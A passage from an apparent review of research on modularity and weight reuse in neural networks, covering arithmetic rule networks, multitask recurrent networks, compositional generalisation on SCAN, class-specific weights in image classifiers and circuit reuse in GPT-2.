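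Giving each rule separate outputs very likely contributes to the separation. Each weight in the output layer leads to one rule's answer, so it can serve only that rule. A unit in the last hidden layer starts with connections to all 35 outputs. If the penalty leaves it connected to only one rule's seven outputs, every weight leading into the unit also serves only that rule. Separation can spread backwards from the outputs in this way, which would explain why it is strongest in the deepest hidden block. By contrast, in the network that added and multiplied through shared outputs, the masks overlapped more in the last layer than in the middle.

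Separate outputs aren't sufficient, since the same network had them when the penalty strength was 0, and its deepest block was no more specialised than its first. The result seems to need both separate outputs and the penalty. All the other tasks that Shi and colleagues tried, including those for the transformer, also gave each rule its own outputs. Testing a network with one shared block of outputs and an extra input to identify the rule would show how much separation the penalty produces without separate outputs.

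### Rebuilding a rule from extracted parts

Shi and colleagues also tested whether the extracted parts work outside the network they came from. They rebuilt a(a+b) from these parts in two ways, without further training. In the first, they used the addition part to compute a+b, rounded its outputs to zeros and ones, and fed them, together with a, into the multiplication part. In the second, they ran the parts for a² and ab side by side and fed their rounded outputs into the addition part. For a = 5 and b = 9, the first method computes 14 × 5 and the second 25 + 45, and both give 70.

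Both routes recovered much of the full network's accuracy on a(a+b), and the first did slightly better on average. At strengths 5 and 10, both matched or exceeded the full network, which was possible because the full network had not mastered this rule. In the worst case, it got 78% of binary digits right, so if errors were independent, it would get all seven right only about 18% of the time. Guessing gets about half the digits right, so high accuracy relative to the full network is less impressive here than in the networks of Csordás and colleagues, which gave almost perfect answers.

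The test shows that a small part can perform its operation on another part's output, but not that the network reuses its adder when it computes a(a+b) itself. The experimenters chose the parts, rounded the intermediate results and passed them to the right inputs, so they did the routing that Csordás and colleagues consider difficult for a network to learn. Passing the results was easy because inputs and outputs used the same binary code.

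The recombination does not depend on sparsity either. It also worked with parts from networks trained without a penalty, although those parts were much larger. One could even run the complete network twice, reading a+b from its outputs and then feeding that sum back in to be multiplied by a. Comparing the extracted parts with this simpler procedure would show how much extraction reduces accuracy.

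## Recurrent networks trained on many short cognitive tasks

Neuroscientists have trained recurrent networks on tasks that laboratory animals also learn, such as looking towards a spot of light or remembering where it appeared. A single network learns between 11 and 20 of these tasks, and many of them need the same steps, so it has more chances to reuse weights than a network that learns two sums or five arithmetic rules. *Task representations in neural networks trained to perform many cognitive tasks* (Yang, Joglekar and colleagues, 2019) introduced the task set, and later studies trained new networks on shorter versions of it. Most of these studies measure unit activity rather than weights, partly because researchers can also measure activity in a brain.

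### Twenty tasks with common inputs and outputs

In the 2019 study, the network receives three kinds of input. A fixation input tells it to wait, and when that input switches off, the network should respond. Two rings of stimulus units each represent a direction, and the two rings stand for two senses or features, such as motion and colour. Finally, there is one rule input per task, and only the one for the current task is on. The network answers through one fixation output and one ring of units for the direction of its response. Six of the tasks are:

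| Task | What the network receives | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Go | one stimulus | its direction, once the fixation input switches off |
| Delayed Go | one stimulus, which disappears before the signal to respond | the remembered direction |
| Anti | one stimulus | the opposite direction |
| Decision 1 | two stimuli on the first ring | the direction of the stronger one |
| Context decision 1 | stimuli on both rings | the direction of the stronger one on the first ring |
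| Match to sample | two stimuli, one after the other | respond only if they match |

At each step, the list h of unit activities changes according to

$$h_{t+1} = (1-\gamma)h_t + \gamma\,\phi(Wh_t + Vu_t + b)$$

where u is the input, W holds the weights between the units, V holds the input weights and γ sets how fast the activity changes. A rule input stays on for the whole trial, so it adds the same list of numbers at every step. In a network with 256 units, all 20 tasks run through the same 65,536 weights in W, and this added list is how the network distinguishes them. Any of those weights could serve every task or only a few.

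### A unit's share in each task

Yang, Joglekar and colleagues measured how much a unit takes part in a task by its *task variance*, which is the variance of its activity across the task's different stimuli, without noise. If a unit's activity doesn't change with the stimulus, it has a task variance of zero. To compare tasks A and B, they used the *fractional task variance* of unit i:

$$\text{FTV}_i(A,B) = \frac{\text{TV}_i(A)-\text{TV}_i(B)}{\text{TV}_i(A)+\text{TV}_i(B)}$$

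Suppose a unit's activity for four stimuli is 0, 2, 4 and 2 in the Anti task, and 1, 1, 2 and 2 in Decision 1. The variances are 2 and 0.25, so the fractional task variance is 1.75/2.25, or about 0.78, and the unit is used mainly in Anti. A value of −1 would mean that the unit responds to the stimulus only in Decision 1, and a value of 0 would mean that it responds equally in both tasks.

The measure doesn't capture what a unit does with the stimulus. It also misses steady activity. A unit whose activity is 5 for every stimulus in a task has a task variance of zero, but other units may rely on that constant signal, and silencing the unit could ruin the network's performance on the task.

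### Clusters that serve several tasks

After training one network on all 20 tasks together, Yang, Joglekar and colleagues grouped its units by their task variances. The units fell into a dozen or so clusters, each active in a different subset of tasks. The researchers then silenced the clusters one at a time. One cluster mattered mainly for the Anti tasks. Another mattered both for decisions between simultaneous stimuli and for decisions that require remembering the first stimulus until the second arrives. The clusters therefore correspond better to steps that several tasks need than to individual tasks.

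The two context-decision tasks illustrate this division. In each, the network receives stimuli on both rings and must compare those on one ring while ignoring the other. One group of units responded mainly in the first task, a second group mainly in the second, and a third equally in both. Silencing the first group made the network fail the first task but did not affect its performance on the other decision tasks. Silencing the third group impaired performance on all the decision tasks.

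The weights fit this account. The first ring had strong, orderly connections to the first group but not to the second, and both groups sent excitation to the third. The rule input for the second task had strongly negative weights to the first group, which kept it silent during that task. The network that added and multiplied could separate its tasks in the same way.

The third group bears on the question raised by double addition, because the network used it to find the stronger stimulus on either ring, which is the same function applied to separate inputs. Unlike the two sums, however, these tasks share outputs, and the theory of linear networks without gates predicts that shared outputs will lead to a shared code. Another of the 20 tasks requires the network to combine evidence from both rings, which is easier if signals from the two rings arrive in the same form.

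### Why the activation function matters

Yang, Joglekar and colleagues trained 256 networks to see what produces the clusters. The networks covered every combination of four *activation functions* (the function φ), two architectures, two kinds of starting weights, four strengths of a penalty on weights, and four strengths of a penalty on activity. The number of clusters ranged from 2 to 30, the lowest and highest their procedure allowed.

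The activation function affected the number of clusters most. More than 80% of the networks with ReLU or softplus, a smooth version of ReLU equal to ln(1 + eˣ), had over five clusters. Both functions have no upper limit. About 80% of the networks with tanh, which ranges from −1 to 1, or retanh, which replaces the negative values of tanh with zero, had only two clusters. The penalty on weights had much less effect, although a similar penalty strongly separated the five rules in Shi and colleagues' networks. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because those rules had separate outputs and Shi and colleagues' scores measured individual weights.

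The 2019 study left the effect of the activation function unexplained. Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, proposed an explanation based on interference. If two computations would disturb each other, it helps to give them *orthogonal* patterns of activity, which means that the sum of the products of their entries is zero:

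$$p\cdot q = p_1q_1 + p_2q_2 + \dots + p_nq_n = 0$$

If activities can't be negative, two patterns are orthogonal only when no unit is active in both, because the products of each unit's two activities must sum to zero and none of them can be negative. With tanh, activities can be negative, so the patterns (1, 1) and (1, −1) are orthogonal even though both use both units. Penalising activity strengthens this separation in non-negative networks because it reduces activity in units that a task doesn't need.

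If this explanation is right, retanh networks should separate their units too, since their activity can't be negative. In Driscoll and colleagues' networks, units varied in few phases of the tasks with every non-negative activation function, but the 2019 study found few clusters with retanh. The two studies used different measures and training settings, and a unit can be active in few tasks without belonging to a distinct cluster. It is therefore unclear whether the lower limit on activity or the absence of an upper limit matters more.

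### The same patterns of activity in different tasks

Driscoll and colleagues also asked what the clusters compute. They reduced each ring of inputs to two numbers, which ruled out the five tasks that show two stimuli on one ring at once and left 15 tasks.

They looked for *fixed points*, states at which the network's activity stops changing as long as the input stays the same. Setting $h_{t+1}$ equal to $h_t$ in the update rule gives

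$$h^* = \phi(Wh^* + Vu + b)$$

The solutions depend on the input u, so the network can have a different set of fixed points in each phase of a trial. While the network stores a direction, for example, its fixed points form an approximate ring, with each direction at a different place on the ring. Activity near the ring moves onto it and stays there, which preserves the direction after the stimulus ends. At first, the ring is positioned so that the output weights don't pick up activity on it. When the fixation input switches off, the ring rotates into a position where they do, and the network responds.

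Driscoll and colleagues call such a pattern of activity around a set of fixed points, which carries out one step of a task, a *dynamical motif*. To test whether two tasks use the same motif, they changed the input gradually from one task's to the other's:

$$u = (1-\alpha)u_1 + \alpha u_2$$

They raised α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 and found the fixed points at every step. They counted the motif as shared if a fixed point moved smoothly without changing its stability, and counted the motifs as different if it jumped or its stability changed.

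Tasks that required remembering a direction shared one ring, even when the direction came from different input rings. Two tasks that required sorting stimuli into categories shared a pair of fixed points, one for each category. But the fixed point for responding immediately towards a stimulus was not continuous with the one for responding away from it after a delay. Some steps were unique, including those for judging whether two stimuli match.

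The test can miss sharing, because a different path between the two inputs might reveal a smooth connection. It also relies on mixed inputs that the network never received in training. Limited network size doesn't seem to explain the shared motifs. Driscoll and colleagues trained networks nearly ten times as large, without noise, and expected them to use separate motifs, but these networks also shared motifs.

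### Silencing and transfer

Driscoll and colleagues then silenced clusters of units in a 128-unit network. Silencing one cluster impaired performance only on tasks with a delayed response. In those tasks, the ring no longer rotated far enough for the outputs to read it, while activity during the stimulus hardly changed. Silencing another cluster impaired performance on tasks that require a response away from the stimulus, but had little effect on the fixed points of a task that requires a response towards it. Clusters did not match motifs perfectly, since the cut-off between clusters was arbitrary and they sometimes had to silence two neighbouring clusters together.

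The transfer experiment is more directly about weights. They trained a network of 256 units on some of the tasks and then froze all its weights. To teach it a new task, remembering a direction and responding in the opposite one, they added one new rule input and trained only the 256 weights leading out of it.

A network already trained on the 14 other tasks learned the new task quickly. A network trained on only two tasks, one that required remembering a direction and one that required responding away from a stimulus, also learned it quickly. A network trained to remember directions but only to respond towards them learned more slowly and less reliably. Networks with no earlier training learned very slowly or failed.

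Success in this test isn't enough to show reuse, because even networks that lacked the opposite-response motif sometimes built a new one just by changing the rule weights. But networks learned faster if they had already trained on the right steps, which shows that this training had given the frozen weights something useful. Like the experiment with masks that favoured old weights for shuffled digits, this one shows that a network can reuse weights when the procedure encourages it, but not how much it would reuse if every weight could change.

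Sometimes the network needs no further training at all. Yang, Joglekar and colleagues activated several rule inputs at once in the combination

$$\text{Anti} + (\text{Delayed Go} - \text{Go})$$

and the network performed Delayed Anti well. Subtracting Go from Delayed Go leaves roughly the signal to remember, which the network could add to Anti. A similar combination failed for the matching tasks, so the network had not learned all its tasks as sums of parts.

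### Units and directions

Driscoll and colleagues suspected that tanh networks also separate computations, but in a way that measurements of single units can't detect. Saha and colleagues tested this in October 2026 with new networks trained on 11 of the tasks. They first compared Anti with Decision 1, which have no computation in common. They counted a unit as specialised if its fractional task variance was above 0.5 or below −0.5, meaning that its variance was more than three times as large in one task as in the other. By this measure, 74% of the units were specialised in softplus networks and 30% in tanh networks.

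The activity of 256 units is a point in a space with 256 axes, one per unit, and several directions (fixed mixtures of units) together span a *subspace* of it. Suppose two units respond to a stimulus s with (s, s) in task A and (s, −s) in task B. Each unit varies equally in both tasks, so its fractional task variance is 0, and silencing either one damages both tasks. Now let d be the direction (1, 1)/√2 and remove the activity along it:

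$$h \rightarrow h - (d\cdot h)\,d$$

In task A, (s, s) becomes (0, 0), but in task B, (s, −s) does not change, because its two entries cancel in d·h. The network uses the same units for both tasks, but separate directions.

Saha and colleagues trained a transformation to find such subspaces and then removed each one throughout the trial. They scored the separation by the smaller of the two intended drops in accuracy minus the larger of the two unintended drops, with zero as the minimum. If removing A's subspace costs task A 60 percentage points and B 10, and removing B's costs B 50 and A 5, the score is 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40. The scores for Anti and Decision 1 were:

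| What they removed | Softplus | Tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Units with the most one-sided task variance | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Directions at right angles to each other | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Directions at any angle | 0.70 | 0.47 |

Searching for better units to remove raised the tanh network's score only to 0.08. The network therefore looks entangled when one removes units but fairly separable when one removes directions, and both results are correct because they concern different interventions.

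The transformation is unlikely to be so flexible that it can separate any two tasks, given the results for the other task pairs. When Saha and colleagues compared Decision 1 with its delayed version, or with the context version, the best score in either kind of network was about 0.05. Random transformations with the same flexibility also failed in a related experiment, where networks judged either motion or colour.

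These pairs also help distinguish the effect of similar computations from that of inputs and outputs. All the tasks have the same outputs, but Anti and Decision 1 separated while the pairs that need the same comparison did not. So when tasks have the same outputs, the similarity of their computations does seem to affect how much they share. The low scores can't measure how much, though. If the delayed version uses everything Decision 1 needs, damaging the network can't impair Decision 1 alone, even if the delayed version also relies on other parts of the network.

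Brains also seem to reuse subspaces. In *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces*, Tafazoli, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2025) recorded neural activity in monkeys that switched between three related tasks, and found that the same subspaces carried relevant information in several of the tasks.

### Task load and the order of training

Wu and colleagues, in *Task-structured Modularity Emerges in Artificial Networks and Aligns with Brain Architecture* (2026), trained recurrent networks on a single cognitive task, on several tasks together, or on several tasks added one after another. Networks that learned several tasks became more modular than those that learned one, especially when the tasks demanded more representational capacity than the network had. Adding the tasks gradually produced the most modular networks, which also performed better than the others after selective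 pruning of their connections.

The effect of capacity need not contradict Csordás and colleagues' warning that small networks share more weights, because a modular network can still share weights across tasks. If two tasks in an overloaded network both need a memory, they may use the same tightly connected group of units, which would raise both modularity and sharing. Béna and Goodman's results are another reason for caution, because groups of units in their networks could be clearly separate in their connections but hardly specialised in function.

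Wu and colleagues also tested whether the pattern of connections is useful without its learned values. Shi and colleagues report that keeping a learned modular pattern but resetting the weights improved later learning, particularly when capacity was limited. This transfers the layout but doesn't reuse the weights, because the network has to learn every value again.

In the 2019 study, Yang, Joglekar and colleagues also trained networks on one task after another, discouraging changes to weights that were important for earlier tasks. The two context-decision tasks then had far fewer units of their own than in networks trained on all tasks at once, and most units served both. Recordings from monkeys that had learned similar tasks looked more like the sequentially trained networks.

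A similar penalty had the opposite effect in the student with two hidden units, where it pushed the second task onto the idle unit. The larger networks had already learned simpler decision tasks, so protecting those weights may have preserved a common decision circuit and left less freedom to build task-specific ones. Wu and colleagues' result doesn't settle the matter, because it concerns how modular the connections are, not how many tasks each unit serves.

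### From activity to weights

Activity is good evidence about which weights a task uses when units are silent, but not when tasks share units. A silent unit's outgoing weights have no effect, so if two groups of units are each silent in the other's task, as in the context-decision tasks, the two tasks use separate outgoing weights. Low task variance is weaker evidence, because a unit that is active at a constant level also has low variance.

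Shared units are weaker evidence of shared weights, since two tasks can use the same units through different weights. Even units in the same cluster can have quite different weights because they respond to different stimulus directions. One therefore has to remove weights to find out which connections each task depends on.

Activity can even carry information that the network doesn't use. In the motion-and-colour networks, Saha and colleagues found one direction in the activity that predicted the motion signal well and another that did the same for colour. Removing either direction changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The computation depended on larger subspaces of about 15 dimensions for each feature.

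The rule weights provide a more direct comparison. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* (2026) reports on 20 networks, each trained on five choice tasks. Four of the tasks had highly correlated rule weights and largely overlapping subspaces, and the trained networks hardly needed the cue that distinguished them. Given the same options, the recurrent weights therefore receive nearly the same signals in all four tasks, so the tasks probably depend on the same weights. The fifth task, which presents its options one after the other and requires memory, used a nearly orthogonal subspace and still needed its cue.

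A network's connections and activity can also become modular together. *Growing Brains* (2023) trained a recurrent network on several tasks built from common parts, using a method designed to encourage modules. Units with similar functions ended up close together and connected to each other. According to the abstract, modules in activity may last only as long as a particular input, while modules in the connections remain available for later tasks.

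The mask method may be misleading for networks with tanh, because two tasks that use separate directions but the same units could have heavily overlapping masks, as in the example with four weights. This might partly explain why addition and multiplication looked more entangled in the LSTM than in the feedforward network, since a standard LSTM uses tanh and the feedforward network used ReLU. It can't be the whole explanation, because the LSTM used largely separate weights for its two additions. Comparing the masks of ReLU and tanh versions of an LSTM-sized recurrent network, both trained on addition and multiplication, would show how much of the overlap comes from the activation function.

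## Rules and classes within a single task

Within one task, a network may need the same rule for many examples, such as the rule for "twice" in both "walk twice" and "jump twice". If it used separate weights for each pair of words, it could get every training example right and still fail on an unseen pair. The gated linear networks avoided this failure on untrained routes once their input groups shared a common code.

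### Commands with missing combinations

Lake and Baroni's SCAN dataset tests whether networks generalise to new combinations. A network must turn a command such as "jump twice" into the actions JUMP JUMP. *A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks* (2025) describes the commands as templates with slots. An action slot takes "jump", "run", "walk" or "look", and a direction slot takes "left" or "right".

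The "simple" version of SCAN divides the commands at random into training and test sets. In the "length" version, the test commands are longer than any in training. In the "add jump" version, "jump" appears in training only as a command on its own, but the test commands use it in combinations. Ordinary networks do well on the simple version and badly on the others. In *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization* (2025), transformers trained directly on SCAN still failed on longer commands and new templates.

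Csordás and colleagues consider two explanations. The network may have learned a general rule for "twice" but represent "jump" in a form the rule can't use, because "jump" appeared only by itself in training. Or it may have learned no general rule, only patterns that indicate when to output each action.

To separate the two, they trained an LSTM and a transformer on the simple version, which includes "jump" in many combinations. They then froze the weights and trained a mask on the training set of a restricted version, such as "add jump". This set still contains every rule the network needs, since "walk twice" demonstrates "twice" and "jump" demonstrates jumping. The mask did not change the word representations, so "jump" kept the representation learned from the full data.

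The masked networks did much worse on the held-out combinations than on the full data, so the mask had removed weights that were needed for "jump twice" but not for "jump" or "walk twice". In the LSTM, the clearest difference was in the output layer, where the mask removed almost half of the weights leading to JUMP. Csordás and colleagues think the network had learned to detect many separate patterns that require JUMP, which the output layer then combined.

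### What the fall in accuracy leaves open

A poor representation of "jump" can't be the whole explanation, because the word representations were trained on the full data. But the network may still have had a general rule. The masked networks did better than networks trained only on the restricted set, though Csordás and colleagues call this advantage marginal in one place and significant in another.

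The mask penalty could produce the same fall in a network that uses one rule throughout. Suppose ten weights lead to the output for JUMP. Each adds 1 to JUMP's score when the command is just "jump", but only 0.5 in a longer command, where the signal is weaker. The best competing output scores 3.5. The full network therefore scores JUMP at 10 and 5, and gets both commands right with the same ten weights. Four weights are enough for "jump" alone, so a mask trained on the restricted set can remove the other six. JUMP's score in the longer command then drops to 2, and the network gets it wrong. This would look like evidence that some weights are reserved for particular combinations, even though the mask only removed the safety margin from a rule that both commands share.

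Spare weights were a real problem in the SCAN experiments, where Csordás and colleagues had to shorten the word representations before masking worked.

A general rule could also fail this test without any spare weights. A network might carry out "twice" by copying the current action into a second store, with one unit per action in each store. It would need separate copying weights for walking, running and jumping. These weights all do the same job, so the network follows a uniform rule, but it doesn't reuse weights to do so. The restricted set never uses the jumping weight, so the mask removes it. If the network had trained on the restricted set from the start, it would also have failed on "jump twice", because no example would have trained that weight.

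One way to check for spare weights would be to weaken the penalty and see whether accuracy on the held-out combinations recovers before the mask becomes too large to be informative. Another would be to train a mask on a random selection of commands from the simple version and test it on the rest. If accuracy fell as far, pruning itself would be the likely cause. Csordás and colleagues' masks for the full data are a weaker control because they were trained on every kind of combination.

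*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) raises a broader objection to learned masks. If the weights a mask removes don't matter, then removing only part of each weight should do no more harm than removing all of it. According to the paper, masks would very likely fail this test if someone chose the partial removals to do as much damage as possible, so the resulting subnetworks probably don't reflect how the full network works. The paper did not test this prediction on SCAN, but it would be easy to do so.

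### Easy and hard mathematics

Csordás and colleagues ran a similar experiment on the Mathematics Dataset, a set of school-level questions written as text. They trained separate transformers to add or subtract, solve linear equations, differentiate, sort numbers and collect the terms of polynomials. They trained each network on easy, medium and hard questions, then trained a mask on the easy questions and tested it on the hard ones.

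Accuracy dropped on all five kinds of question, although the same rules apply at every level of difficulty. The size of the drop is hard to interpret because the hard sets may contain some easy questions, which would keep accuracy above zero even if the masked network got every truly hard question wrong.

The objections to the SCAN result apply here too. One sample question asks for the derivative of 30595j⁴ + 254j³ + 1559873. If easy questions tend to have shorter numbers, a mask trained on them can remove weights that handle the fifth or sixth digit. The network would then not reuse weights across digit positions, but it could still have a general method for differentiating.

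### A subnetwork that generalises better than the whole

In *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, Kumon and Yanaka reversed the procedure and trained masks on the combinations that the network had not seen. They first trained small transformers either to translate English into Japanese or to turn sentences into logical formulas (semantic parsing). In the training sentences, phrases such as "on the table" described only direct objects, as in "The child broke a cup on the table". The held-out sentences attached such phrases to indirect objects ("gave the girl in the room a hat") or to subjects ("The friend in the room broke a cup").

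They used one part of the held-out sentences to train the masks and another to test them. The table gives the percentage of answers that were exactly right:

| Phrase attached to | Task | Full network | Masked network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | Translation | 47.0 | 91.4 |
| Indirect object | Parsing | 55.3 | 91.2 |
| Subject | Translation | 0.0 | 57.0 |
| Subject | Parsing | 0.1 | 12.4 |

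Since the masks were trained on examples of the missing combinations, the training may have created some of this ability. But the same procedure reached only 12.4% on subjects in parsing, so it can't produce every ability. If most of the improvement on indirect objects came from an ability already in the weights, these networks contained a solution that other weights prevented them from using. This is a third possibility besides the two Csordás and colleagues considered.

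Kumon and Yanaka then erased grammatical information from the network's activity to find out what the better subnetwork relied on. Erasing all information about how words group into phrases reduced accuracy almost to zero. Erasing only the information about phrases attached to indirect objects reduced accuracy less, although a fully general solution would need it. They conclude that the subnetwork combines a grammatical solution with a non-compositional one. In translation, the non-compositional part appeared within the first 200 of 500 rounds of training, while the grammatical part kept improving.

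The results for subjects support reuse better. Erasing information about phrases attached to direct objects considerably improved accuracy on subjects, especially in parsing. Kumon and Yanaka infer that the subnetwork can use information about attached phrases in either position, but had fitted too closely to direct objects.

More varied training also helped. With added sentences in which a relative clause described an indirect or direct object, the full network's accuracy on indirect objects rose by about 40% in both tasks, and the network appeared to rely more on the relevant grammar.

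*Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) also uses pruning to look for subnetworks with compositional structure, but it retrains the network between rounds of pruning, whereas Kumon and Yanaka kept the original weights frozen. Some of the structure it finds may therefore come from the retraining.

### Weights for a single class of image

Image classifiers are a different test because their classes are not supposed to follow one rule. Researchers still usually expect the classes to share features, since an edge or a wheel can help identify many kinds of object. Csordás and colleagues therefore looked in CIFAR-10 classifiers for weights needed for only one of the ten classes.

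They trained one mask on all ten classes and then ten more, each with a different class left out. A mask trained without airplanes can remove any weight used only for airplanes. It could also cut the connections to the "airplane" output, so they fixed the output layer's mask to the one trained on all classes. Any drop in accuracy then had to come from weights removed in the layers that detect features.

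In a small convolutional network, accuracy on the missing class dropped by 40 to 60%. In ResNet-110, a much deeper network with 93% accuracy before masking, it dropped by almost 100%. Accuracy on the other classes dropped little in either network. Csordás and colleagues conclude that both networks depend heavily on features specific to one class.

The errors also suggest which features the classes share. With the weights specific to airplanes removed, the small network often misclassified airplanes as birds or ships, probably because all three tend to appear against a blue background. Cats and dogs were so closely related that removing the weights specific to one improved accuracy on the other.

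But these weights may be less exclusive than they seem. The network still has ten outputs, but the mask is trained on only nine classes, so "airplane" is always a wrong answer. Lowering the airplane score therefore reduces the loss, and training may remove a weight that helps a lot in detecting airplanes even if it also helps slightly in detecting birds. To test whether the airplane features survive, one could freeze the masked network and retrain only its output layer on all ten classes. If the network recognised airplanes again, the mask would have suppressed the airplane output more than the features used to detect airplanes.

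The small network was trained with *dropout*, which randomly silences units and encourages redundant pathways. Without dropout, the loss on the missing class was roughly 30 to 40% smaller. Csordás and colleagues take this to mean that dropout makes networks rely more on class-specific weights. But the difference could also come from redundancy, if a mask for nine classes removes spare copies of shared features that the tenth class needs more than the others do.

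### Subroutines that can be removed separately

Lepori, Serre and Pavlick point out in *Break It Down* that none of these experiments is a direct search for the weights that implement one rule, such as "twice". They search for such weights in networks that learn a rule with two parts, which they call *subroutines*. If a network computes each subroutine in its own removable subnetwork, they say it has *structural compositionality*.

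In the vision tasks, a network sees four images and picks the odd one out. One rule requires two shapes to touch and one to be inside the other. Three images satisfy both conditions and the fourth doesn't. Two other rules combine the number of shapes with one of these conditions. The language tasks use four sentences. In one task, three sentences have a singular subject and a singular verb, while the fourth has a mismatch, as in "the pilot that loves the minister are tall". Another task pairs words such as "himself" with the nouns they refer to.

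Lepori and colleagues trained two convolutional image networks, ResNet50 and Wide ResNet50, and a four-layer language transformer, BERT-Small. Nearly all the networks learned their rules almost perfectly. They left out an image transformer because it never reached 90% accuracy. For each condition in a rule, they trained a mask on questions that depend only on that condition, then inverted the mask to remove the weights it had selected. If the network computes "inside" and "touching" separately, removing the weights for "inside" should mainly harm questions in which the odd image fails the "inside" condition.

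The analysis covered 16 combinations of network type, rule and subroutine. In all 16, the masked network did significantly better on its own subroutine than on the other. This is weak evidence because masks on random networks produced the same kind of difference. The removal test is more informative, and its results were significant at the 5% level in 8 of the 16 cases, including three of the four language cases.

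In the removal test, random ResNet50 networks fell to chance on both subroutines, while random BERT-Small networks often kept the subroutine they should have lost. Trained networks differed significantly from random ones in seven of the ten comparisons, including all four for language. So many of the trained networks separate the two subroutines, but far from all of them do.

The choice of masks also makes the networks look as separable as possible. Lepori and colleagues tried up to 24 combinations of mask settings for each trained network and subroutine, and kept the one that gave the clearest separation in the removal test on validation data. They reused these settings for the random networks instead of searching again, which biases the comparison in favour of the trained networks.

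In the ResNet50 networks trained on number and touching, removing the weights for "touching" mainly damaged that subroutine, but removing the weights for "number" did not selectively damage "number". Lepori and colleagues describe the subnetwork for "touching" as small and the one for "number" as more diffuse. The mask sizes don't fit this description well, because in two of the three networks the masks for "touching" kept between 6 and 8.2 million weights, while those for "number" kept fewer than 0.7 million.

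Masks for the same subroutine didn't always agree either. In one ResNet50 trained on "inside" and "number", the three masks for "inside" had an intersection over union of at least 0.96 in every layer, but for the three "number" masks it ranged from 0.13 to 0.52. Apparently, many different sets of weights can determine the number of shapes. The same kind of redundancy makes the SCAN result hard to interpret. The overlap between the two subroutines was lower still, at 0.03 to 0.32. Masking single weights doesn't automatically produce low overlap. *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* (2026) warns that such masks often overlap heavily even when they preserve accuracy, and it masks whole units or channels instead.

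*Pretraining*, which means first training a network on other material or another objective, made the subroutines in BERT-Small more consistently separable but had no clear effect on the image networks. However, BERT-Small started from publicly available language-model weights, whereas the image network was pretrained only on images from the same three tasks. The different results may therefore reflect the variety of the pretraining data rather than a difference between language and vision.

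### Separate subroutines need not be reused

The results of Csordás and Lepori are compatible because they mostly concern different properties, although Liu and colleagues describe them as mixed evidence on whether networks are modular. "Inside" and "touching" are different functions, so finding them in separate weights is evidence of specialisation. The SCAN experiments test for reuse, meaning whether one function uses the same weights in every command. A network could have separate weights for "twice" and "left" and still have several sets of weights for each.

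Lepori and colleagues' design gave little opportunity to observe reuse, because their image networks apply the same weights to all four images by construction and each compound rule had its own network. To test reuse, one could train a single network on both "inside and touching" and "inside and number", with an extra input to identify the rule. One could then find a separate mask for "inside" under each rule. If the two masks overlapped almost completely, and removing the weights in either one impaired the network's ability to compute "inside" under both rules, the network would be reusing the same subroutine.

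A similar test would suit SCAN. After training a network on all the commands, one could remove the weights it needs for "walk twice" but not for "walk". If the network then failed on "jump twice" but could still carry out "jump", the two longer commands would depend on some of the same weights for "twice". This result would be harder to confuse with the loss of a safety margin than the original test's, because it comes from a command that wasn't used to train the mask.

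Separate subroutines don't guarantee correct generalisation either. Lepori and colleagues give the example of a system that represents colour and shape separately but assigns blue a very low probability, and so classifies a blue circle as red. They leave open how structural compositionality relates to generalisation. *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* (2026) reports that a measure of structure in a model's representations predicts generalisation to new combinations, and that adding this measure to the training objective improves that generalisation. But the measure concerns representations, and two commands can share representations without depending on all the same weights.

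Researchers can also combine separate subnetworks themselves. *CircuitTree* (2026) joins separately discovered circuits into a system that transcribes short English syllables, a task none of the circuits was trained on. An algorithm outside the original network connects the circuits, much as Shi and colleagues connected their adder and multiplier by hand. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that such recombination works only if one part's output is in a form the next part can use. A network that learns "twice" for walking must meet the same requirement to apply the rule to jumping.

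## Components shared between tasks in language models

A language model learns many tasks from one body of text, and all of them use the same input and output vocabulary. If common inputs and outputs encourage sharing, as Csordás and colleagues concluded from their arithmetic networks, language models should share many weights between tasks. But these models have billions of weights, and researchers usually compare tasks by looking at parts much larger than single weights.

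### Heads, blocks and circuits

A transformer keeps a list of numbers, called the *residual stream*, for each position in the text. Each layer adds to this list in two steps. First, several *attention heads* work in parallel, each with its own weights. Each head selects, or *attends to*, certain positions in the text and adds information from them to the list. Then the layer's feedforward network, or *MLP block*, adds its own result. Researchers usually call its hidden units neurons. Because heads and MLP blocks only add to the stream, each of them can directly affect components many layers later.

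A *circuit* is the set of components that produce a given behaviour. Researchers find circuits using *activation patching*. They take two prompts that differ in one detail and have different answers, run the model on one prompt, and replace a component's output with its output on the other. They then measure how far the model's preference shifts between the two answers. *Path patching* also holds the other components fixed, which shows whether the component affects the answer directly or through a particular later head.

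Testing hundreds of thousands of neurons separately would take too long, so most recent studies estimate the effect with a gradient:

$$\text{score}_i = \left(z_i^{\text{original}} - z_i^{\text{alternative}}\right)\frac{\partial m}{\partial z_i}$$

Here $z_i$ is the activity of component $i$ on each prompt, and $m$ measures how strongly the model prefers one answer to the other. A component scores highly only if its activity differs between the prompts and the answer depends on that activity. A component that has the same activity on both prompts scores zero, even if the model can't do the task without it. The circuit therefore depends on which pair of prompts the researchers choose.

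### Two tasks in GPT-2

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compares two tasks in GPT-2 Medium, an early OpenAI model with 384 attention heads. In one, the model reads that Matthew and Robert had fun at school, then must complete "Robert gave a ring to" with "Matthew". In the other, it reads a list of objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and must give the pencil's colour.

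Earlier work on a smaller GPT-2 had found the circuit for names. In that circuit, some heads detect that "Robert" occurs twice. *Inhibition heads* use this signal to reduce the attention of *mover heads* to the repeated name. The mover heads copy whatever they attend to into the output, so they copy "Matthew". The circuit for colours also starts by detecting a repeated word, "pencil", and ends with mover heads that copy a colour. In between, *content gatherer heads* bring information about the question to the end of the text, and the repetition indicates what to look for rather than what to avoid.

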